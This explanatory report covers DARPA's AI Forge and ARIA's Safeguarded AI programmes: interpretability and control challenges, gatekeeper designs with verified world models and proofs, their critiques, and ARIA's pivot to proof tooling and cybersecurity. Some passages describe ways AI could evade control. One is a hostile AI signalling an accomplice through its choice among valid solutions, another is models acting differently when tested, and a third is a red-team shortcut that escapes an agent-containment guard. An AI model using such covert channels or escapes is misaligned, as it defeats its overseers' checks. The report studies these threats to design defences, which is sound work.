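| Trace failures that emerge over long interactions, without seeing inside the model | Defend against attackers who probe a system repeatedly and adapt |
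| Produce explanations automatically and check that they are true | Keep a group of AI agents working when an attacker has subverted some of them |
| Make the plans and actions of AI agents traceable | Secure systems that go on learning while in use |
| Evaluate AI-generated science when the AI knows more than the experts | Create benchmarks credible enough for certification |

The control thrust aims to make AI systems reliably carry out people's intentions, and to limit and correct them when they don't. Many AI safety researchers use "control" more narrowly, to mean safeguards that would work even if a model were trying to get around them. DARPA's meaning includes these safeguards and much of what those researchers would call alignment.

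### What a project would have to show

Each challenge starts from a "driving question". For the first interpretability challenge, the question is how to turn recent academic work on the causes of models' behaviour into tools that let operators predict, explain and audit what a model does. DARPA complains that many current methods can show only that a feature correlates with a model's decision, not that it caused the decision.

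Suppose a model examines 200 ships and marks 100 as suspicious. One pattern of internal activity appears for 90 of the suspicious ships and only 10 of the others. Researchers think the pattern represents a ship that has switched off its tracking signal, and that it leads the model to mark ships as suspicious. They can test whether the pattern affects the decision by suppressing it and showing the model the same 90 suspicious ships again. If the model still marks 88 of them, the pattern mostly accompanies the decision without causing it. If the model marks only 15, the pattern probably helps cause the decision, provided that suppressing other patterns of similar strength doesn't have the same effect.

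That experiment would only be a start, because DARPA also wants to know how such mechanisms behave under stress and how the model's logic shifts during operation. In the example, the researchers might have to predict, before running the model, which ships it would mark once an enemy began sending false tracking signals. Their predictions would also need to be more accurate than those from a simpler method, such as guessing from the model's past answers. A negative result would be hard to interpret too, because a model may have several routes to the same answer, and disabling the one it normally uses may change very little.

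DARPA's report has no pass mark for this challenge. CLARA's bidders had numerical targets before they wrote their proposals, whereas an AI Forge team may have to suggest its own. That is reasonable when nobody knows what is achievable, but it will make the projects hard to compare.

Access to models could be a bigger obstacle. The first funding cycle offers frontier models and computing power through the cloud, and teams don't host the models themselves. If a team can only send prompts to a company's model, it can study failures from the outside, as the second challenge requires, but can't suppress anything inside the model. To do that, it would have to experiment on a model with public weights and then argue that the result also applies to frontier models.

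### How the forum chooses

In June 2026 DARPA asked universities to describe their AI research and their ability to sign contracts quickly. *AI Forge Program* (2026), the official request for information, describes awards called Project Ventures, which are worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to one year. DARPA expected to make several a year. It received nearly 130 responses, which shows wide interest, although a response was limited to eight pages and did not commit a university to anything.

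A forum of universities, companies and government agencies is supposed to choose and manage the projects, with a nonprofit, Riverside Research, to administer it. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a guide from the company that runs the forum's website, sets out the procedure:

1. Riverside sends the solicitation to the forum's members.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
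3. The forum's Governing Council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day.
4. The council picks the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each.
5. The winners work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5 million including overheads, with computing budgeted separately. Teams are expected to release their results under a permissive open-source licence. New solicitations should follow about every six months, and losing teams can revise their ideas and try again.

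This procedure should be fast. Ranka, the former DARPA program manager, allowed three months for contracts, while DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), an ordinary solicitation from the same office, gave bidders 11 weeks to write a full proposal. Jackel complained that DARPA's usual method wastes the losing bidders' time, and a five-page abstract wastes less of it.

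The limit of one abstract per university is harder to defend. Carnegie Mellon can submit only as many as a college with a handful of AI researchers, so its administrators have to decide which of many groups may compete. They could reject an unusual idea before anyone at DARPA sees it. Researchers can partly get around the limit by joining another university's team.

Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, even as technical leads, but need government approval before the pitch stage. American AI laboratories rely heavily on students from abroad, so these rules could exclude or delay some of the people best able to do the work. Nonprofits and companies can't apply on their own, although a university can propose them as partners. The restriction matters because independent organisations such as METR do some of the main work in AI safety.

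### A council in place of a program manager

In a classic DARPA program, Marge would have chosen the goal and the teams himself, with his superiors' approval. He is still the program manager of AI Forge, but companies and agencies helped define the problems, and the Governing Council selects the teams. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including IARPA, the Navy and Cyber Command, but doesn't name the council's members.

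One clear advantage of a council is that an agency may be readier to adopt the result of a project it helped choose. But a council is the kind of committee that the ARPA model was designed to avoid, and one representing a dozen agencies may pass over the divisive proposals that ARPA-E's program directors tended to favour. If companies join the council, they will also help decide who studies the weaknesses of their products. DARPA has already told universities that company representatives may review their submissions after joining the forum.

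The short awards also change the work. The first phase of HACMS took longer than an entire Project Venture. A team with 12 months has little time to hire anyone, let alone recover from a failed first attempt, so it will probably propose to extend something it has already begun. But the council can drop a weak line of research by not funding it again. It can also respond to a new kind of model within months, which would have helped TrojAI.

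GovSignals' description of the procedure doesn't include testing by an independent team. The winners demonstrate their results to the people who selected them. CAISI would be an obvious candidate to run blind tests like those its parent institute ran for TrojAI, but it would need many more kinds of test than TrojAI did because each project addresses a different question.

AI Forge's budget looks modest. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a reprint of a government press release, puts it at $40 million without specifying the period covered. At the first cycle's limit per project, that would pay for 26 projects if none of it went on computing or administration. The $40 million is also slightly less than the average DARPA program manager oversees in a year.

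### What has happened so far

No award was public by late October 2026, when DARPA was still writing about the forum in the future tense and named no winners on its program page. The first cycle had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. The forum then had 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. If all 129 enter a cycle and ten teams win, about one in thirteen will succeed. If the first projects start around the end of 2026, they will finish around the end of 2027.

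The companies' role is equally unclear. Eight of them attended the workshop, but GovSignals' list of participants contains only agencies and universities. DARPA is still trying to attract companies by promising that they can gain credibility in national security and help shape how the government verifies AI systems. No company commits models, money or staff in any of these documents. Access to a frontier model's internal activity would probably help the interpretability projects more than a larger grant.

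The challenges may already have changed. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the forum's page for the second cycle, lists nine challenges in four thrusts. The new thrust, AI assurance, covers the verification of scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, and the evidence needed to keep trusting a system as conditions change. Verification was previously under interpretability, where it fitted poorly because it concerns a model's output more than its workings. The two challenges now under interpretability are predicting failures early and establishing their causes. Poisoned training data and systems that keep learning no longer have challenges of their own.

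GovSignals attributes the new list to a second DARPA report, but DARPA's program page still showed three thrusts in late October, so the forum's website is the only evidence for the change. The website also lists CAISI under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name probably follows from President Trump's order to rename AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's efforts to comply with that order.

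If the new list is right, a team that won in the first cycle with a project on continual learning would spend its year on a problem that was already no longer a priority. Frequent revision keeps the program up to date but gives researchers little reason to start projects that need several cycles.

### Do national-security aims suit alignment research?

Defence and alignment research share many problems. An officer who relies on an AI system needs to know when it is about to fail and whether it is pursuing the goal it was given. DARPA's report discusses systems that learn the wrong goal in training and systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. Alignment researchers have worried about both for years. They also often lack a customer who has to certify a system before using it and will pay for the evidence, and military and intelligence agencies can fill that role. The results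 are meant to be open source, so researchers with no interest in defence could use them too.

The case against AI Forge starts with DARPA's stated hypothesis that this research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. A better interpretability tool might reveal that a system is unfit for use, but it might also lead an agency to put AI into weapons sooner, causing more harm overall even if each system is more reliable. Control, as DARPA uses the term, also protects the operator's intentions, whether or not they are good for anyone else.

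DARPA's military needs also lead it to close some questions that safety researchers might want to leave open. In the challenge on systems that keep learning while in use, DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks only how to make such systems secure. But safety test results may no longer apply to a system that has changed since the tests, and a civilian funder could reasonably pay for research on whether such a system should be used at all. In several other challenges, DARPA asks for safeguards that don't reduce mission performance. These are easier to adopt, but the requirement discourages work on safeguards that would be worth having even if they did reduce performance.

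DARPA says it wants to "steer the broader AI community" towards national-security needs, and NSF expects the intelligence community to supply use cases. AI Forge is unlikely to redirect the whole field because it has a few dozen projects at most. It could have more influence on university researchers who have few other ways to pay for frontier-scale computing. Basic interpretability research is likely to be distorted least, since a method for finding what causes a model's decisions should work whether the model is sorting ships or insurance claims.

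## What did ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to prove?

Safeguarded AI set out to prove that very capable AI systems could run things like electricity grids with a mathematical limit on the chance of harm. It was closer to a classic ARPA program than AI Forge is, because one person supplied both the goal and the design. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", spent five years developing the idea, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. As ARIA's Programme Director, he published his thesis in February 2024 and revised it after comments from experts and the public.

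*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) starts from a weakness in how developers test AI. They ask a model a finite set of questions and release it if few enough of the answers are unsafe, but users then ask other questions or build the model into larger programs that no one tested. Skilled people who try to provoke bad answers can't try everything either. Dalrymple wanted a statement that, from any starting conditions within a defined range, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most some agreed figure. In ARIA's launch announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), he compared this with the assurances people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

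### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple's plan was to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world, which would let the AI act only with a checked guarantee. The work would go roughly like this:

1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and other people review every change to it.
2. The people affected agree which risks are acceptable, and the experts turn their decision into a precise specification.
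3. Developers adapt a frontier model to the task and train it into a system whose behaviour is easier to verify.
4. An AI searches for a proof that this system meets the specification in the model.
5. A simple program checks the proof, and the system goes into use only if the proof is valid.

The plan depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. People can inspect and verify a small checking program, so they don't have to trust the AI that found the proof. A fast verifier could also check each action while the system runs, and hand control to a simple backup whenever it can't approve one. The verifier would only have to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two, which is easier than proving that the main system will behave well for years.

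A valid proof might not be enough to contain a hostile AI. If 1,024 different power schedules all meet the specification, the AI can use its choice among them to send a ten-bit message to an accomplice. Nora Ammann, who worked on the programme as a technical specialist, suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have exactly one acceptable solution, so the specification would need extra rules to single one out.

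### World model, specification and verifier

In May 2024 Dalrymple and 16 co-authors described a wider family of such designs, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its environment. For each state and action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what could happen next.
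- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of AI system and world model, for example the probability of an injury.
- **Verifier:** an algorithm that calculates that number or puts a bound on it.

The AI system's guarantee holds if the verifier's result falls within a permitted range. The world model gives a set of probability distributions because people often don't know the probabilities. One distribution is enough to describe a fair coin, but if someone may have bent the coin, the model needs a set, perhaps covering every chance of heads from 40 to 60 per cent. The verifier must show that the system is safe for every distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, by allowing for anything a person might plausibly do without trying to predict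 it.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of building each component. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Standardised tests are at level 2, and strong guarantees begin at level 8. The most demanding specification would encode everything that humans might want in every situation, but the authors think much weaker ones would be useful. Their definition of a guarantee also includes estimates that become reliable only as computing time increases, so a guarantee can fall well short of certainty.

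One of the paper's core authors was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. At the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, he, Dalrymple and two other co-authors, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, realised how similar their plans were. Neural networks can be confidently wrong in new situations, so for the world model Bengio proposed training networks to represent many possible theories of the world, weighted by how well each fits the evidence. He joined Safeguarded AI as its scientific director in August 2024.

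### A small guarantee, worked through

Suppose an AI controls a machine that can be normal, stressed, shut down or failed. At each step, a normal machine becomes stressed with probability 0.01 and otherwise shuts down safely. A stressed machine fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise shuts down. A machine that has shut down or failed stays that way. The specification requires that a machine that starts out normal have at most a 0.001 chance of ever failing.

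To prove this, the AI gives every state a value, with 1 for failure.

| State | Value | Average value one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.001 |
| Stressed | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |
| Failed | 1 | 1 |

The checker has to confirm that no number in the last column is larger than the value beside it. If that is so, the average value can never rise from one step to the next. A machine that starts from normal has a value of 0.001, so its average value is still at most 0.001 after any number of steps. No state has a negative value and failure has a value of 1, so the average must be at least as large as the probability that the machine has failed by then:

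probability of failure ≤ average value ≤ 0.001

Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale, and Dalrymple listed supermartingale certificates among the kinds of proof for the programme. In this example, multiplying 0.01 by 0.1 gives the same answer, but the method is useful for systems with too many paths to follow, because the checker only needs to look one step ahead from each state. The check also catches false values. If the AI claimed a value of 0.0005 for the normal state, the checker would find an average of 0.001 one step later and reject the proof.

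But the checker can't verify the model's probabilities. If a stressed machine actually fails with probability 0.2, the true chance of failure from normal is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, twice the limit. The proof would still be valid for the model, even though the model is wrong about the machine.

A more cautious modeller could have said only that a stressed machine fails with a probability between 0.05 and 0.25. The proof would have to cover the worst case, so the stressed state would need a value of 0.25 and the normal state 0.0025. The limit of 0.0025 is correct, since the real risk is 0.002, but it no longer meets the specification. The AI would have to find a safer way to run the machine, or someone would have to measure the machine more precisely. If a stressed machine's real failure probability were 0.3, even the cautious model would understate the risk.

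### Three claims to disprove

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas and gave each of them a sceptical claim to disprove.

| Technical area | Sceptical claim | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | Software in which experts who aren't mathematicians can write models and specifications, with a proof checker for AI systems |
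| TA2, Machine Learning | An AI that provably met such a specification would not be competitive | A trained controller, tested in simulation, that has proven safety limits and outperforms uncertified ones |
| TA3, Applications | Nobody would use such an AI, because the economy would adopt ordinary AI | An organisation that runs one in production |

TA1 had separate parts for the mathematical theory, the software and the user interface. The theorists had to find a language that could combine many kinds of model, from differential equations to probabilistic models, so that, for example, a model of an epidemic could feed into a model of electricity demand during a lockdown. TA2 covered AI that helps write models, AI that searches for proofs, the training of verifiable systems, and a process for the public and other affected groups to decide which risks to accept.

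TA1's results were to be open source, partly so that rival companies or countries could check one another's certificates, while TA2's were to stay in one secure institution. Dalrymple feared that a method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also help people with bad specifications, so he wanted a board to decide what to release. Technical areas in ARPA programs often need one another's results, but here the area that most needed outside testing would also be the most secret.

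ARIA gave the programme £59 million over four years. The launch announcement allotted £3.5 million of this, about 6 per cent, to the first call for proposals, in TA1, and gave no figures for the rest. Dalrymple planned to start with the theory and then pay possible users in TA3 to work out what they needed. He had originally put TA3 last, but moved it forward after critics warned that the tools might not suit any real application.

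According to its page *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA later funded six teams in an additional part of TA1 to connect the technical work with law and public decision-making. They included a lawyer working on AI that follows the law and a researcher studying how to combine people's different safety preferences. ARIA chose nine teams for TA3. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes two of them. One aimed to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid, and the other to measure the reliability of AI that automates business processes.

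Power grids suited the plan well because engineers understand them, operators already have controllers to compare new ones against, and savings are valuable. ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid in 2022/23 at £7 billion, so saving 1 per cent for one year would exceed the programme's whole budget.

The plan was less definite about how to measure success. The TA3 teams would build the benchmarks for TA2, which would give the evaluation some independence. Dalrymple intended to judge the theory researchers largely by how much they built on one another's work. That is reasonable for early mathematics, but a group can build extensively on an idea that turns out to be useless. The final goal was a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field, but the plan set no numerical threshold for how much better or safer the AI had to be.

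### Why a demonstration might change anything

Making a power grid cheaper to run would not by itself protect anyone from a dangerous AI elsewhere. The larger aim, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* later summarised it, was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. Dalrymple hoped scientists would see this approach as a practical route to superhuman AI. Companies and governments might then agree to follow it while using gatekept AI to strengthen society's defences, such as by securing critical infrastructure against "rogue" AI.

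He set two conditions. The safe route had to make the world secure against rogue AI within 15 years and, in the meantime, provide more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. To show why these conditions mattered, he modelled two competitors who each choose a safe design or a mainstream one. This table shows what a competitor can expect, on a scale where 0 is an AI catastrophe and 1 is winning the race with mainstream AI that works as intended.

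| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the other, so neither gains by switching alone if both have chosen safe designs or both have chosen mainstream ones. Even if a safe design works, each side will use it only if it expects the other to do the same. This is the best argument for spending public money on a demonstration and a consensus as well as on the mathematics.

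These numbers are assumptions. Dalrymple gave mainstream AI a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and safe designs 0.6 per cent, choosing 50 on the grounds that it is the least confident choice. If the other assumptions stay the same, a player who puts the mainstream risk below about 34 per cent does better by choosing mainstream AI, even when the rival chooses safe. Many developers probably put it below that. Showing them that gatekept AI is profitable wouldn't persuade them unless they also became more worried about mainstream AI. The real race also has more than two competitors.

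### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

The most common objection, which the machine with a wrong failure rate illustrates, is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Andrew Dickson (2024) makes this argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain faults, but no proof covered the landing. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, which have failed about half the time. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent. The proofs in HACMS had a similar limit, because they assumed that the hardware worked.

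Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that time studying the threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down where others can challenge them. They also show how to allow for mistakes. Suppose a proof rules out any violation in the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each of *n* steps. The system should then stay safe in reality with a probability of at least:

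(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With *ε* at 0.001, the assurance falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 steps, which is less than 17 minutes for a controller that acts every second. To keep it at 99 per cent over the same 1,000 steps, *ε* would have to be about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller. Operators could instead approve the system for short periods and renew the approval each time.

Ammann adds that a model can be reliable without being precise. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody knows the exact temperature. This answers much of Dickson's complaint that researchers could never collect enough data about the starting conditions. Ammann also proposes monitors that compare the world with the model's predictions and switch to a safer controller when the two differ. Agustin Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson misdescribed the approach, which aims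 for a measurable limit on the failure rate and doesn't need to reduce it to zero.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He is right to object to the word "guarantee", but monitoring is still useful when the guarantee depends on a model, because the model could be wrong. If a few failures are tolerable, a monitor can reveal that a machine under stress is failing twice as often as expected. If a disaster can happen only once, the monitor would have to detect some earlier sign of it.

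### What counts as harm?

A sample specification in Dalrymple's thesis requires a probability below 0.0001 that someone suffers harm under the AI's control that they would not have suffered if the AI had done nothing. This comparison keeps the AI from being blamed for accidents that would have happened anyway. But it also means a grid controller that let a hospital lose power would meet the specification if the power would have failed without the controller.

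Dalrymple and colleagues offer another definition that avoids this. An action causes harm if it makes the outcome worse than a default level and a different action would have led to a better outcome. But someone has to choose the default, and no proof can settle which one is right. Suppose an AI picks a treatment that leaves a patient at 0.5 on a scale of well-being, when the best treatment would have given 0.9. The AI has harmed the patient if the default is the usual treatment, at 0.6, but not if the default is no treatment, at 0.3. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

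Dickson doubts that anyone can specify the harms that matter most. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context, so even a perfect test for false statements would miss some misinformation. He also criticizes the suggestion that machines for making DNA could come with a proof that their products are harmless. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds thought a proof of harmlessness would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

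Proponents respond mainly by proposing to prove something narrower. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework paper, wrote under Ammann's post that a biosafety board could list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. Ammann suggests checking whether any protein from a virus could help it enter a human cell. This would block some useful gene therapies, and it wouldn't cover other routes to harm, such as the gene editing that Dickson mentions. Omohundro's list is easier to verify because experts decide what is safe, so the proof doesn't have to establish that. But the list would slow research on new sequences, which is much of what people want these machines for.

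Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She sees it as a good fit for power grids, supply chains and software security. This narrower scope makes the plan more believable, but it leaves out the way most people use AI and much of the persuasion and manipulation that worry safety researchers.

### Is the task too large?

Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing verification tools. Researchers sometimes simplify verification by treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact, but their conclusions may then fail on the real machine. Omohundro agrees that verifying large language models directly is unlikely to be practical. His version doesn't restrict how the model produces an answer, but the model must supply a proof with each one, and the gatekeeper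 checks only the answer and its proof. Dalrymple's plan also allowed developers to train a smaller network for each task and verify that network.

Both replies address the size of the model but not the size of the world model and the proof. Writing proofs has usually taken scarce experts a long time, as it did for the seL4 microkernel, and Ammann expects AI to do most of this work. She notes that in about a year, AI systems went from solving 26 per cent to 63 per cent of the problems in a standard test of formal mathematics. Dickson expected such help to come too late. AI systems have become much better at formal proof since Ammann and Dickson wrote, so the labour of proving is now a weaker objection. But better provers would not correct the failure rate in the worked example, because that requires measurement.

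Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks people could easily turn an AI that only answers questions into one that acts, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. A gatekeeper protects against this only where people can't bypass it, which is partly why Dalrymple wanted an international consensus as well as a working system.

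Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the framework paper was less than a year old and ARIA was funding projects to test it. More papers could not settle the argument, and the programme would have been worth its cost if it had shown clearly whether the approach worked. But ARIA changed the programme's direction before TA2 and TA3 could show this.

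## Why did ARIA redirect Safeguarded AI, and what is it doing now?

ARIA redirected Safeguarded AI because general-purpose AI models improved faster than David Dalrymple had expected when he designed the programme. In 2025 the agency cancelled its search for a machine-learning team, and in 2026 it dropped the second round of work on physical systems such as power grids. The programme still has £59 million, but it now concentrates on tools for mathematical proof and on cybersecurity. Its priority is no longer the demonstration at the centre of the original plan, in which a powerful AI would run a physical system behind a gatekeeper.

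### The machine-learning team that ARIA never hired

In April 2025 ARIA (2025) opened a competition for an £18 million grant that would pay one non-profit organisation to do all of the programme's machine-learning research. In the first phase, up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA planned to close applications for the grant itself on 1 October.

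ARIA never awarded the grant. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought general models would soon acquire many of the skills the team was supposed to develop. He told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably choose none of the applicants.

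It hadn't occurred to Dalrymple that he could abandon the competition so close to the deadline until the technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call. Dalrymple doesn't give a date, but if ARIA kept to its timetable, they made the decision about two months before it became public. His account also doesn't mention the applicants, who may have spent months on proposals that ARIA would never judge.

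Two results from late 2026 suggest that he was right about one of the skills, proving that software is correct. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. According to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, Google DeepMind spent four weeks on the encryption in the messaging app Signal, and its system proved several of the main security guarantees. When the researchers gave it older versions of Signal with known flaws, the proof failed, as it should have.

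The Signal proof was too long for people to have written by hand in four weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines on the mathematics of the protocol, and another 5.3 million to show that the instructions in the finished program did what the mathematics required. The agents also marked 1 per cent of the code for people to review. If that means 1 per cent of the proof, people still had about 65,000 lines to read.

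The developers reported these results themselves, although DeepMind is releasing its proof so that others can check it. The results also cover only part of the canceled team's job, which included developing AI to help experts model the physical world and training controllers with proven safety limits. Nobody can define a power grid as completely as engineers can define a processor's instructions, and proofs about Signal are no evidence that general models can do this harder work.

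### The end of the planned grid demonstrations

In the first half of 2026, ARIA canceled the second phase of its work on applications to physical systems. The nine existing teams could finish their projects, and ARIA said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress. One of the nine, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their work, and identified where a safeguarded AI would be most useful. This was preparation for a controller with a guarantee, which would have been built in the second phase.

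ARIA said on the programme's web page that it changed direction because rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm. The applications teams were supposed to demonstrate a new way of selling access to powerful AI, in which customers would get a system for a particular job, with a checked guarantee, instead of a general chatbot. This reduces the danger from AI only if the most capable models aren't also on sale in the ordinary way. If a grid operator used a gatekept AI but an attacker could rent an equally capable chatbot, the operator's guarantee would not stop the attack.

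The hypothesis that proved false was a prediction about what AI companies would release. It did not concern whether a verified controller can run a grid safely or more cheaply than existing ones, so ARIA's decision shouldn't count as evidence against the mathematics. ARIA still values grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design at hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

### The second thesis

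Ammann took over as Programme Director in 2026 and published a new thesis in May. The thesis gives another reason for the change: an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple's original calculations depended on such an agreement, but better defences help even without one. A water company that installs a more secure firewall is safer whether or not anyone else does. The programme therefore now aims to make society harder to attack, and focuses less on changing how companies deploy AI.

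The thesis also renumbers the technical areas, so "TA2" means different things in documents from 2025 and 2026.

| 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | TA1, Tooling |
| TA2, Machine Learning | Canceled, with its £18 million moved to tooling |
| TA3, Applications | TA2, Applications, starting with cybersecurity |

The £18 million is more than the £14.2 million ARIA first offered three to six teams for the toolkit's software and user interface combined, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tooling. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

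The toolkit is meant to let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs at once while a few people supervise them. It still needs the common mathematical language that Dalrymple wanted. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most of today's databases.

The new emphasis is on storage. Programmers normally keep code as text, and when two people edit different files, the software that merges their work reports no conflict. One agent might raise the top speed of a water pump while another lowers the pressure a pipe is rated to withstand. Each change is harmless alone, but together they could burst the pipe. The planned toolkit's database would also hold a theorem that the pressure never exceeds the pipe's limit. It would accept a change only with a proof that the theorem remains true, so it would reject the second change and name the rule it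 breaks. To keep this fast enough for AI agents, the database would recheck only the parts a change affects.

If software checks every proof, the mistakes that remain will mostly be in the specifications and assumptions. The designers of the user interface therefore want to show unusual cases and counterexamples to help people notice when a specification doesn't mean what they intended. Another group is working on problems between organisations. A regulator that receives a company's proof has to know that it applies to the software the company actually runs, and the company may want to show this without revealing its code.

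The toolkit will be open source by default, as Dalrymple always intended, but the plan for a secure institution to guard the machine-learning results ended when the grant was canceled. In his 2025 interview, he said he hoped frontier companies would train their models on the toolkit, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than an ordinary software test. That would make the companies' models better at formal reasoning and the toolkit more useful, but ARIA wouldn't control those models and they would have no gatekeeper.

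The toolkit's theorists aim to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages. At least seven of their projects had closed by late September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, which doesn't distinguish projects that finished from any that ARIA stopped. Ammann's thesis lists as further reading an April 2026 paper by two of the theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on combining stability proofs for the parts of a system into a proof for the whole. A large grid would need something like this because nobody could prove much about all of it at once, but the result is mathematical and not yet a working tool.

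### Eight projects in cybersecurity

Ammann chose cybersecurity first because AI has made attacks easier. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters, she argues that AI tools that find bugs help attackers and defenders about equally, but that defenders then have to install a fix without interrupting the service, which takes time. A proof could rule out a whole class of bugs before anyone looks for them.

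ARIA's 20 May call for proposals offers some evidence that AI can supply the proofs. In a test of 12,504 specifications, ordinary language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82 per cent of the tasks in one verification language, 44 per cent in a second and 27 per cent in a third. But according to the call, only 30 to 40 per cent of cybercrime losses don't depend on phishing, other trickery or tampering with suppliers, so even perfect software would leave most of the losses.

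ARIA planned to spend £20 million on three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, and one "red team", which attacks it. By early December 2026 it was backing eight projects with £22 million. The programme's web page mentions the targets of only two: containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

The projects were to run in eight-week sprints. A blue team would build and verify a component for six weeks, a red team would attack it for one, and in the last week the blue team would study the attacks and agree on a new target with ARIA. In the first project to contain an AI agent, for example, the blue team might write a guard program that lets an agent change files only inside a folder called "work", and prove that the guard rejects every request for a file whose address doesn't begin with that folder's name. The red team might then put a shortcut inside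 the folder that leads to the computer's password file. The guard would allow the change because the shortcut's address begins with "work". The proof would still be valid, but the team would have specified the wrong thing, so in the next sprint it would have to prove that the guard checks where a file really is.

For the Android project, one obvious property to prove is memory safety, which HACMS proved for its quadcopter. Suppose a phone receives a message whose length field gives 500 bytes, but the message contains only 100. A program that doesn't check the length reads the next 400 bytes of its own memory as if they were part of the message, and may send private data to a stranger. A 32-bit length field can hold about 4.3 billion different values. Testers can try only some of these with each kind of message, while a proof covers them all. A proof about the source code doesn't rule out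 faults introduced by the compiler. ARIA wants teams to verify the compiled program where they can, and eventually the hardware it runs on.

The red team may have too little time. In HACMS the attackers had six weeks for a test, while ARIA's red team has one week in each sprint to attack every blue team's system. ARIA won't let one organisation serve on both sides, and the red team can watch the blue teams' work throughout, which should help it prepare. But a failed attack after a week is weak evidence that a system is secure, especially if the red team has to divide the week among eight systems.

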